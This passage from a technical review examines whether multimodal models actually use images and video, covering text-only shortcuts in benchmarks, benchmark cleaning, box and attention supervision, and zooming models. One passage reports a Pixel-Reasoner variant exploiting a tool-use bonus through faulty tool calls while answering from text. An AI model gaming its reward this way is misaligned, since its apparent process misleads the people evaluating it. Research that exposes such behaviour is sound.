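PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?"),

where a* is the right answer. For a two-billion-parameter model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the wording made the right answer less likely. Yet the model still often gave much the same response to VQA-RAD questions with and without the X-ray, which the researchers attribute to imagined pictures.

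They could also partly predict this behaviour from the model's internal activations while the image was present. On VQA-RAD, a linear classifier was right 72 to 75% of the time for two models. But they labelled a response as suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Some of those labels may be wrong, because a model that examines an X-ray properly may well reach the answer it would have guessed. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction between the two kinds as a hypothesis. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would prevent only the first kind.

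### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, tests each model under comparison on an existing benchmark without the images and deletes every question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and removes any other questions that model can answer.

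With three models and without the optional step, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. Chance inflates these figures as well, because three models guessing independently would remove 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones even if the text contained no clues.

The cleaned scores are hard to interpret because the deletion keeps only questions that each model got wrong without the image. A model that gives the same answer with the image is therefore wrong again. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Questions with faulty reference answers also tend to remain. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

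The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but each change was between two models with similar final scores, so comparing the models needs care. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five of the 428 questions.

### A flawed benchmark or a model that ignores its images

A high score without images shows that a shortcut is available, but not that models use it when they have the images. A low score isn't conclusive either, because even when a benchmark can't be answered from the text alone, models given the image may still neglect the part relevant to the question.

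In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on image questions without showing them the images. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, six of the models scored 50 or 51% and the seventh scored 57%. Chance is 50% for yes/no questions, so POPE passes this missing-input test almost perfectly. A-OKVQA, a set of four-option questions that call for general knowledge, does not pass, since the models scored 38 to 51% and chance is 25%.

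The researchers then altered the photographs, using only questions whose correct answer was "yes". They blacked out the exact shape of the object, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image-editing model replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
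| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The second column is the least convincing, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove is reasonable evidence of a glove. The last column is a proper intervention test, because something else replaces the glove. The models still reported a glove in 27 to 63% of cases. They were clearly using the photograph, since their accuracy collapsed without one. But they were relying on the rest of the scene, where a baseball player makes a glove likely, and no missing-input test can detect that shortcut.

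Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B did so 81% of the time when the image was covered with heavy noise, but never when there was no image. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 78% and 0%. Both models therefore treated a spoiled image as insufficient evidence but not a missing one, which fits what Asadi and colleagues saw in larger models.

Learned expectations cause other errors. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, for instance, a model counted two legs in an image of a three-legged peacock. With 16 of the solved examples described earlier, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on images that contradicted expectations and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples did more than teach the answer format, which should have helped with both kinds of image. Models of four and eight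 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the images that contradicted expectations. Across both kinds of image, the newer Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5%, and Gemma 4 31B from 75.2% to 86.6%.

### Video questions that need no video

One might expect videos to be harder to guess about, since the questions often concern a sequence of events. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models only the questions and answer options from three popular video benchmarks. They report that 40 to 60% of the questions can be answered from the text, but this range again includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the others, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, where c is chance. Then

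k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

The table shows accuracy without the video, with k in brackets.

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model | 45.0% (27%) | 37.9% (31%) | 53.3% (42%) |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% (29%) | 38.6% (32%) | 46.6% (33%) |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% (31%) | 41.0% (35%) | 57.1% (47%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% (35%) | 52.7% (48%) | 61.0% (51%) |
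| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% (44%) | 61.1% (57%) | 63.4% (54%) |

The best model here, from early 2026, can answer roughly half of the questions without the video, even after the correction. GPT-5 can answer between a third and a half.

The clues in the text are often simple. One question is what a person climbing down a cliff relies on for support, and the answer is a rope. Another is where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options include the sink, the floor and the wok. VideoMMMU and MMVU test expert subjects, so a model may answer from prior knowledge of the chemistry that the video explains. That knowledge is a real ability, but it is different from understanding a video.

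VideoMME was meant to exclude such questions, and its paper reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video. That is below chance, which suggests that the model often declined to answer. Zhang and colleagues got 41.4% from the same model, also without the video. Newer models score even higher, so filtering a benchmark against one generation of models doesn't exclude all the questions that later models can answer without the video. In some comparisons, the newer model's improvement came entirely from questions answered without the video, while the benefit of adding the video stayed flat or shrank.

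### Selecting training questions that need the video

The same problem affects training data. Video-R1-260K is a widely used collection of 263,071 questions, more than half of them about still images. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of the questions correctly from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues' method, VidGround, discards those and trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 by reinforcement learning. Like the coordinate scenes of Ye and colleagues, it needs no evidence labels.

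The results below are averages over the three benchmarks, for all the questions and for those that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video.

| Frames per video | Test questions | Before training | Trained on all the data | Trained on selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | All | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| | Needing the video | 42.9% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| 32 | All | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| | Needing the video | 44.4% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
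| 64 | All | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| | Needing the video | 46.3% | 42.9% | 47.9% |

Training on the selected data gave scores 4.6 to 6.2 points higher on all the questions than training on the full data. But the gain over the untrained model was only 2.2 to 2.4 points. The rest of the difference, about half of it or more, arose because training on the full data made the model worse.

The comparison with the full data is also confounded. The full-data model is Video-R1, which another team built with supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. A supervised fine-tuned version of the same base model averaged 50.9% with 16 frames and 55.1% with 64, both below the base model's own averages. Some of the harm may therefore come from supervised fine-tuning rather than from questions with textual clues. Training on a random 69% of the questions with the same recipe would have isolated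 the effect of the selection.

If VidGround's filter taught the model to use the video, the gain should be larger on questions that need the video than overall. With 32 frames it was larger, at 3.2 points against 2.4 overall. With 16 frames the two gains were almost equal, and with 64 frames the gain was smaller on questions that need the video, at 1.6 points against 2.3 overall. TW-GRPO, a rival method that didn't use the filter, scored 48.2% on those questions with 64 frames, slightly more than VidGround's 47.9%.

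The filter also doesn't separate questions that need the video from those that are too hard or have a wrong reference answer, since GPT-5-mini fails on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering with three models. Keeping the 160,837 questions that at most one of them could answer raised the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points over the simple filter. A stricter version, which kept 147,850 questions, did worse than the simple filter. The method costs little to run and is probably worthwhile, but these results don't establish that it reduced reliance on text.

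### Marking the relevant moment

Evidence in a video can be labelled with a start and an end time, as evidence in an image can be labelled with a bounding box. NExT-GQA, released in 2024, adds such labels to NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday actions, their order and their causes. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) notes that some NExT-QA questions can be answered without the video. NExT-GQA leaves out descriptive questions because their evidence may run through the whole video.

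Its labels are mainly for testing. According to *TOGA* (2025), the training set has 34,132 questions with answers but no times, so a model has to learn where the evidence is from the answers alone. The main score counts a response only if the answer is right and at least half of the predicted segment lies inside the true one:

IoP = length of overlap / length of predicted segment ≥ 0.5.

If the true moment runs from 10 to 20 seconds, a prediction of 14 to 18 seconds has an IoP of 1, though its IoU is 0.4. A short segment in a likely place can therefore get a high IoP, which doesn't measure whether the answer depended on the segment.

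Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What You Ask is What You Ground*, found that two earlier methods marked nearly the same segment of a video whatever the question was. The segments predicted for different questions about the same video overlapped by an average of 85.7% for one method and 88.9% for the other, while the true segments overlapped by only 21.3%. The marked segment can therefore hardly have been the evidence for each answer.

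The cause lies in how the methods combine their inputs. They process the video before the question has any influence on it, then add the question as a single item to a long list of frames and sum the list, which leaves little trace of the question. Seo and colleagues' own model, GroundFormer, passes information from the question and the candidate answers into the frames first. It then scores each candidate answer a by

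score(a) = Σ<sub>t</sub> p(t | a) · p(a | t),

where p(t | a) is the attention that the candidate gives to frame t and p(a | t) is the candidate's share of the support at that frame. A candidate scores well only if the frames it attends to also favour it over the others.

This brought the overlap between the segments predicted for different questions down to 28.2%, close to the true figure. But when Seo and colleagues measured whether questions with overlapping true segments also had overlapping predicted segments, they found only a modest improvement. The correlation rose from about 0.005 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. GroundFormer could still choose a candidate because of its wording, since it mixes the candidates' wording into the frames.

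*Chrono* (2024) restricts the answering model to the evidence more strictly. Its localiser, trained on moment labels from another dataset, takes 60 frames and selects a segment. The answering model then receives 60 new frames from that segment only. As with the rationale models for text, the answering model cannot use evidence from the rest of the video, but it can still guess from the question.

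### Swapping the rest of the video

*Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that deals with the correlation directly. In the paper's data, the answer for videos showing a running track was usually "race". A model trained on them may answer "race" when asked what a man on a track is doing, even if he is jumping.

Their method, IGV, divides each video into 16 clips and learns to sort these into clips that matter for the question and clips that don't. It has no labels for the relevant moment. It trains with three penalties:

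L = L<sub>answer</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>L<sub>rest</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>L<sub>swap</sub>.

L<sub>answer</sub> penalises wrong answers when the model receives only the selected clips. L<sub>rest</sub> penalises it for favouring any answer when it receives only the other clips, so that it should not predict "race" from the track alone. L<sub>swap</sub> penalises any change in the prediction when the method replaces the other clips with clips from different videos, perhaps of the sea. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

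On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, the full method raised accuracy from 36.1% to 40.8%. Selecting clips with only the first penalty scored 36.0%, no better than using the whole video. Adding L<sub>rest</sub> gave 37.4% and adding L<sub>swap</sub> gave 38.2%. The improvement came from these added penalties, which make the track useless. Training a selector only on right answers does not teach it to leave out the track, because the track helps it answer correctly.

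These scores come from ordinary tests, where "race" is still usually the right answer when the video shows a track. Weakening that prior therefore can't alone explain them, whereas it could explain the scores of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP. But Li and colleagues didn't use a shifted test, such as one with more jumping on tracks, so it is unknown how much reliance on the background fell. They also caution that the swapped clips might introduce new shortcuts.

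### Visual exercises without region labels

*V-GIFT* (2026) adds training questions that a model can't answer from the text alone. In one exercise, a program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, and the model names the angle. In another, the model matches marked points in a greyscale image to a shuffled list of their original colours. In the third, it picks which of three points in a second image corresponds to a marked point in the first. Programs generate all the questions and answers, using existing vision models for the third exercise, so no one has to label regions.

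The exercises are a small addition to ordinary training on images and instructions, 3% or 10% depending on the model. On four benchmarks that emphasise perception, the average score rose by 0.9 points for two older models and from 65.7% to 66.9% for the newer OneVision-1.5-4B. Most of the newer model's gain came from BLINK, where its score rose from 48.8% to 52.5%.

A control run that repeated 3% of the ordinary training data instead of adding exercises averaged 65.6%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The timing of the exercises also mattered. With one of the older models, a separate stage of exercises before the main training had almost no effect. A stage after the main training cut the average from 57.8% to 39.9%, because the model lost much of its ability to follow other instructions. Even rotation exercises made from many versions of a single picture raised that model's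 average to 58.4%.

The effect on language priors was much smaller. VLind-Bench tests whether a model follows an image that contradicts common sense. OneVision-1.5's score on the part that measures language priors rose only from 43.0% to 43.6%, and its score on common-sense bias from 58.2% to 58.5%. The exercises seem to have improved perception somewhat, but when the picture showed something unexpected, the model still gave the expected answer almost as often as before.

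## Training models to mark the region that holds the answer

A model that uses the image can still rely on the wrong part of it. In Lan and colleagues' work, models often reported a baseball glove even after an image editor had replaced it, apparently because the rest of the scene made a glove likely. Bounding boxes seem well suited to this problem because they mark the object itself. Several recent methods train multimodal models to attend to the right region or draw a box around it, and most of these methods raise accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they also make the models rely less on the surroundings.

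### Surroundings that suggest an absent object

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches for misleading surroundings. For a target object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists items that often appear near it, such as a road. For each item, an object detector ranks photographs by how confidently it detects that item. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask a model, in three different wordings, whether the target is in the photograph. The item that makes the largest difference to the answers counts as the spurious cue for that target.

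Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes, but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. The table gives average results for the objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Sees the object when it is there, with cue | Without cue | Reports the object when it is absent, with cue | Without cue |
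|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, from early 2026, did best, but the cue still made a clear difference. The method probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, since it picks the largest of many differences. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be harder to see for other reasons, such as its size in the picture. This second problem doesn't affect the reports of absent objects, because there is no object to overlook.

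Warnings in the prompt only partly solved the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL which cue misled it most, its false reports in pictures with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also recognised fewer real objects in pictures without the cue (88.9% instead of 91.9%). Some of the dependence on cues arises before the language model is involved. A simple classifier trained only on the output of a vision encoder, the component that converts the image into numbers, depended on the same cues about as much as Qwen2-VL did.

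Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of objects. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks wrong, then picked out 1,717 of these errors that a misleading feature might explain. Human reviewers kept 194. A typical error is saying that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

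None of the fifteen models tested did better than chance on the original 124 questions. The best scored 37.9%, and random choice would score 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the questions were selected from ones GPT-4o had got wrong, and GPT-4o scored only 15.3%. The generated pictures give a fairer comparison. The best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5% on those with the misleading feature, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

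Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the correlations, without marking any regions, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original, misleading questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Every training picture had an obvious but wrong answer, so the model may have learned partly to avoid obvious answers. Similarly, discarding a model's top-ranked answer raised some scores on VQA-CP. With ordinary questions added to the training data, accuracy was 64.8% on the misleading questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

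### Why a good box may not change the answer

Suppose a picture shows someone walking through snow with ski poles, and the question is what the person is doing. The evidence is the person's feet, which have boots but no skis. Training a model to mark the feet with a box could help it represent them more accurately. If the model writes the box before the answer, it can also use the box when it answers.

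But a model can locate the feet without detecting that the skis are missing. The snow and the poles are still in its input, so it can still answer "skiing" based on them. The surroundings can even help the model draw the box, just as a road helps predict where a hydrant is. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already draw boxes when Yang and colleagues tested it, yet it answered only 33.9% of their original questions correctly.

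### Training attention inside the language model

Current multimodal models divide an image into patches and pass each one to the language model as a visual token, alongside the tokens for the words. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, found that the tokens of the answer pay little attention to the relevant patches. They added a loss to ordinary fine-tuning that penalises this directly:

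L = L<sub>answer</sub> + (λ/N) Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub> ln(P<sub>i</sub> / Q<sub>i</sub><sup>(l)</sup>).

Here Q<sub>i</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is the share of attention that the last token of the answer gives to patch i in layer l, averaged over the attention heads. P<sub>i</sub> is the target share, which is high for the patches that hold the evidence and somewhat lower for their neighbours. N is the number of layers, and the researchers set λ to 1. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when attention matches the target. The targets come from existing boxes, points or the geometry of a drawing, so no one has to label new images.

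The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B separate the effect of the attention loss from that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Task | Before training | Answers only | Answers and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count where two lines cross | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| Say whether a line connects two points | 49.6% | 53.8% | 62.2% |
| Give the coordinates of a red grid square | 6.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |
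| Point to an object in a photograph | 16.8% | 26.3% | 35.8% |

These gains contrast with the 2019 trials, in which attention training had no effect on VQA-CP. One difference is that the new loss applies to every layer of the language model rather than to a single early step. In the line-crossing task, only training with this loss made the average relevant patch receive more attention than the average patch.

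In the two pointing tasks the answer is a location, so training on locations was almost certain to help. The line tasks are better evidence because their answers are a number or "yes" or "no". But their images are line drawings, without background cues such as snow or roads that could suggest an answer. The main experiments also never train a model with the wrong patches as targets, and the loss, like the attention penalty of Hu and colleagues, ignores how much attention goes to the text. On RefCOCO, which asks for a box around a described object in a real photograph, the loss raised validation accuracy only from 90.65% to 91.45%.

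### Boxes written before a diagnosis

In medicine, researchers hope a model will point to the abnormality and describe it before naming the disease. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, created about 12,000 training and test examples of this kind from brain scans of 64 people. Three doctors drew boxes around the relevant regions, described them, graded the changes on standard scales and chose among no, mild and moderate dementia. Models learned to write out all four steps in order, giving the boxes as coordinates in the text.

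This training improved the diagnoses of all five models in the main comparison by 2.9 to 13.5 points over training on the diagnosis alone. For one medical model, ExGra-Med, the researchers also ran a wrong-evidence control, in which they kept each scan's description, grade and diagnosis but replaced its boxes with those from another scan. In another run, they left the boxes out.

| What ExGra-Med learned to write | Correct diagnoses |
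|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| Description, grade and diagnosis | 44.4% |
| The same, after boxes from other scans | 55.4% |
| The same, after the correct boxes | 60.4% |

Wrong boxes beat no boxes by eleven points, and correct boxes beat wrong ones by another five. About two thirds of the apparent benefit of boxes therefore didn't depend on their being correct, though Le-Duc and colleagues take these results as proof that accurate boxes matter. Boxes from other scans may still teach a model where changes usually appear in a brain, or writing coordinates first may help for some other reason. The five-point difference is also less certain than one would expect from 1,542 test images, because they come from only nine people. The difference amounts to about 77 images, fewer than half the average number per person.

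The researchers also tested whether the later steps follow from the boxes. The trained model's boxes overlapped the doctors' boxes by only about 25% on average. Supplying the correct coordinates at test time raised accuracy by only about two points, to 62%, which suggests that inaccurate boxes were not the main reason for its wrong diagnoses. Supplying the doctors' descriptions as well raised accuracy to 99%.

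The diagnosis thus depended heavily on the description, which depended little on the coordinates. (The 99% is not very impressive, since a description such as "no atrophy" nearly reveals the diagnosis.) Accuracy was higher, at 73%, when the correct region was drawn on the scan instead of written as coordinates. The model could evidently use an outline more easily than coordinates, although the size and number of the outlines may also hint at the disease.

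Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5% when an extra loss pulled the internal representation of the description towards that of the marked region. This loss was meant to connect the two steps more directly, but the gain was small.

### Rewarding boxes that overlap the evidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate boxes without prescribing every word of its reasoning. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* presents TreeVGR, a training method that uses 37,000 questions with boxes around all the relevant objects. The model writes box coordinates in its reasoning and never receives an enlarged crop. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 16.8 points on V* Bench, a test of finding small details, and by 13.4 points on TreeBench, the paper's own set of 405 questions.

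Those gains include the effect of rewarding correct answers, so they don't show how much the box rewards contributed. On TreeBench, the target objects cover only 3% of the image on average, so finding them is much of the task. Training could therefore raise accuracy by making the model better at finding objects, even if it still relied on the surroundings as much as before when they suggest an answer.

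Sultan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCORE*, use a more elaborate reward for questions about where things are. Their reference boxes come from an object detector instead of people. A manual check of 262 boxes found 251 correct, and all the errors were among boxes with a detector confidence below 0.70. Each predicted box gets a score against a reference box:

s = [0.8 · max(0, IoU − τ) + 0.2 · label similarity] · v.

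Here τ is a margin that removes credit for slight overlap, and v is the detector's confidence in the reference box. For example, suppose a predicted box labelled "black sedan ahead" runs from 100 to 300 horizontally and 100 to 200 vertically. The reference box, labelled "black sedan", runs from 150 to 350 horizontally and covers the same vertical range. Each box has an area of 20,000. They share 150 × 100 = 15,000 and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The label similarity, based on shared words, is 0.82. With v = 0.8 and τ set to zero for simplicity, the score is (0.48 + 0.16) × 0.8, or about 0.51.

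The method then weights this score by the model's own confidence in the box. When a model writes a coordinate, it assigns probabilities to the possible digits, and spreading them widely means that it is unsure. The weight is 0.1 + 0.9C, where C is the confidence from 0 to 1. A final step combines the weighted scores with a measure of how many reference objects the model found. For the sedan, the resulting box reward is about 0.60 if C is 0.9 and 0.38 if C is 0.2. The total is

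r = R<sub>answer</sub> + 0.2R<sub>format</sub> + gR<sub>boxes</sub>,

where g is 1 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. With full marks for format, the confident sedan box earns 1.80 in total with a right answer and 0.38 with a wrong one.

The factor g makes the box reward depend on the answer, but it doesn't require the model to use the box to reach that answer. In one trial, the researchers skipped the 1,000 worked examples that normally teach the format before reinforcement learning. The model gradually stopped drawing boxes, while its general reasoning and the form of its answers stayed stable, so it could evidently answer without boxes.

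### Removing and corrupting the reference boxes

Sultan and colleagues also ran a partial version of the 2020 random-region test, in which wrong regions had given the same gains as human-marked ones. They corrupted 40% of the reference boxes by deleting them, moving them or giving them another object's label, then retrained the model. The S-Chain control, by contrast, gave every scan the wrong boxes. The table shows the accuracy of versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on OmniSpatial, a test of 1,533 multiple-choice questions.

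| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.90% |
| Rewards for answer and format, no box reward | 45.92% |
| Box reward added, 40% of boxes corrupted | 46.70% |
| Box reward added, original boxes | 48.46% |

The paper emphasises that the model trained on corrupted boxes still beat the untrained one by 2.80 points, but most of that gain also appeared in a model rewarded only for answers and format. Over that model, training with the original boxes added 2.54 points and training with the corrupted set added 0.78. Corrupting two fifths of the boxes thus removed about 70% of the box reward's contribution. This is the opposite of the result for HINT and SCR, and it suggests that the model does learn something from correct locations.

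The differences are small, though. The 0.78 points amount to 12 questions and the 2.54 points to 39, while the standard error of a single score on this test is about 1.3 points. Some of the corruption was also mild, since a moved box could still have an IoU of almost 0.6 with the original. Most boxes stayed correct, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing boxes from that of misleading ones. The case for correct labels would be much stronger if a run with every box in the wrong place had scored about 45.9%.

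In further tests using only questions about traffic, location and routes, the full method scored 56.33%. Counting every reference box equally, however unsure the detector was, lowered the score to 53.33%. Ignoring the model's own confidence lowered it to 52.33%. The set appears to have 300 questions, judging by the percentages, so these drops amount to nine and twelve questions.

In the main results, training with no box reward scored about 53.2% on the same three kinds of question, so a plain reward for overlap, without the confidence weighting, was no better than no box reward. This comparison is rough because the runs were separate. The full method scored 58.0% on these questions in the main results and 56.33% in the other run, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs.

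The largest improvement over training without the box reward was in geometric reasoning, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 36.8%, even though this category belongs to a group of logic questions that often had no usable reference box. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9% on questions that require imagining the scene from someone else's viewpoint. The researchers expected boxes to be of limited use there, because a single image doesn't show the other view.

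Training did make the model's confidence a better guide to whether its boxes were in the right place. Before training, the boxes the model was surest of tended to overlap less with the references. Afterwards, the surest quarter of boxes had an average IoU of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the least sure quarter. A user could therefore place more trust in the location of a box the model was confident about, but the result doesn't extend beyond location.

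SpurLens and SpuriVerse would be good tests of whether such training reduces reliance on surroundings, but neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included TreeVGR, SpatialCORE, the S-Chain models or the models with trained attention. The most useful comparison would be between two models trained on the same questions, only one of them with a box reward. If the boxes work as intended, the model trained with that reward should report hydrants less often in streets that have none, and still recognise as many in warehouses as the other model does.

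### When the answer has to come from the box

When a separate model answers from the marked region alone, its answer depends on how well the region was marked. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup with 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers. Experts marked the evidence in complete units, for example a chart together with its caption. The model under test receives the question and the correct page, and returns boxes around the evidence. A program crops the boxed regions and passes them, with the question, to a fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B. Unlike the answering step in Ground-R1, this model never sees the rest of the page.

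Across 14 models, the average overlap of the boxes and the accuracy of the answers had a correlation of 0.98. Guessing contributes little to accuracy. When the fixed model used InternVL3-38B's boxes, which had an average IoU of only 5%, it answered 5% of the questions correctly. With the experts' regions, it answered 77.0% correctly.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 30,000 automatically generated examples with marked regions. GLM-4.6V-Flash's average IoU rose from 19.9% to 37.2%, and the accuracy of the answers from its crops rose from 35.9% to 52.8%, the best result in the comparison. This was still 24 points below the accuracy with the experts' regions, because the model's boxes were poorer.

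The relationship nearly disappears when each model answers the questions itself from the whole page. In the published scores, the correlation between overlap and accuracy is then about 0.29, and slightly negative without InternVL3-38B. For the two fine-tuned models, separate versions drew the boxes and answered the questions. The clearest case is Kimi-K2.5, which answered 80.0% of the questions correctly from the page, although its boxes had an average IoU of 7.2% and the fixed model could answer only 7.5% of the questions from them.

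## Models that zoom into the image while reasoning

In the SciEGQA test, a separate model had to answer from the marked region alone. Models that zoom in while they reason receive an enlarged crop of a region they have chosen, but they can still see the whole image. OpenAI's o3 worked this way in 2025, and researchers soon trained open models to do the same. Replacing the crops with wrong ones hardly changed the answers of two of the best-known open models, so the crops may not show the evidence behind each answer, even though they appear to.

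### How models learn to zoom

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom into an image while reasoning. After each step of written reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a box in the image. If it writes coordinates, a program crops that region and adds the crop to the model's context, and the model continues reasoning.

The training data contain questions and right answers but no examples of good zooming. The reward for a response is

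R = R<sub>answer</sub> + R<sub>format</sub> + c · R<sub>tool</sub>,

where R<sub>tool</sub> is a bonus for zooming at least once, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nothing in the formula depends on where the model zooms. Marked regions played a part only in choosing the training questions. Among the questions about small details, the researchers kept those that a model could solve by zooming into the correct region.

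The next table compares versions of the model on V* Bench and on HR-Bench, whose questions are about details in 4K and 8K images.

| Training | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Written reasoning only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| Zooming, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Zooming, bonus for any use | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Zooming, bonus if the answer is right | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

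Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V* Bench, and training on the same questions with written reasoning alone gained 17.3. Zooming had a clear advantage only on the 8K images, where the text-only version did worse than the untrained model.

Zheng and colleagues also report that DeepEyes invents fewer objects, based on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a photograph. One version of POPE asks about absent objects picked at random, and training raised the score on it from 87.2 to 91.8. The adversarial version asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, as a hydrant does with a street, so its questions are the most likely to expose reliance on the surroundings. Training lowered the score on that version slightly, from 85.9 to 84.0.

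Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, started from the same model but first fine-tuned it on 7,500 worked examples. Some of these contained a deliberately wrong zoom followed by a correction. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only right answers, the share of responses that used the tool fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. The model was already better at reasoning in text, and many of the questions didn't need a closer look. Su and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

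R = r + α · max(H − u, 0) · z + β · min(N − n, 0).

Here r is 1 for a right answer, u is the share of the model's responses to the question that use the tool, H is a target for that share, and z is 1 if this response uses the tool. The last term penalises a response if n, the number of times it uses the tool, exceeds N. The weights α and β scale the bonus for using the tool and the penalty for overusing it. If H is 0.3 and one response in ten zooms, a response that zooms gets a bonus of 0.2α, and the bonus disappears once three in ten do. Unlike the bonus for DeepEyes, this one doesn't require a right answer.

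The finished model, Pixel-Reasoner, scored 84.3% on V* Bench, compared with 70.4% for the starting model. The version without the bonus stopped using the tool during training but still scored 81.1%. Another version, fine-tuned without the examples of corrected mistakes, learned to exploit the bonus. It made faulty tool calls that returned error messages, but sometimes reached the right answer by reasoning in text, and so received both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

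### Swapping the crop

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran an intervention test on both models, using only responses in which the model had zoomed in. In one run, they kept the written reasoning and replaced each crop with another region of the image that barely overlapped the original box. In a separate run, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning. The table shows how many points accuracy rose or fell after each change.

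| Model | Change | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Wrong crop | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| | Mistake in the text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Wrong crop | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| | Mistake in the text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |

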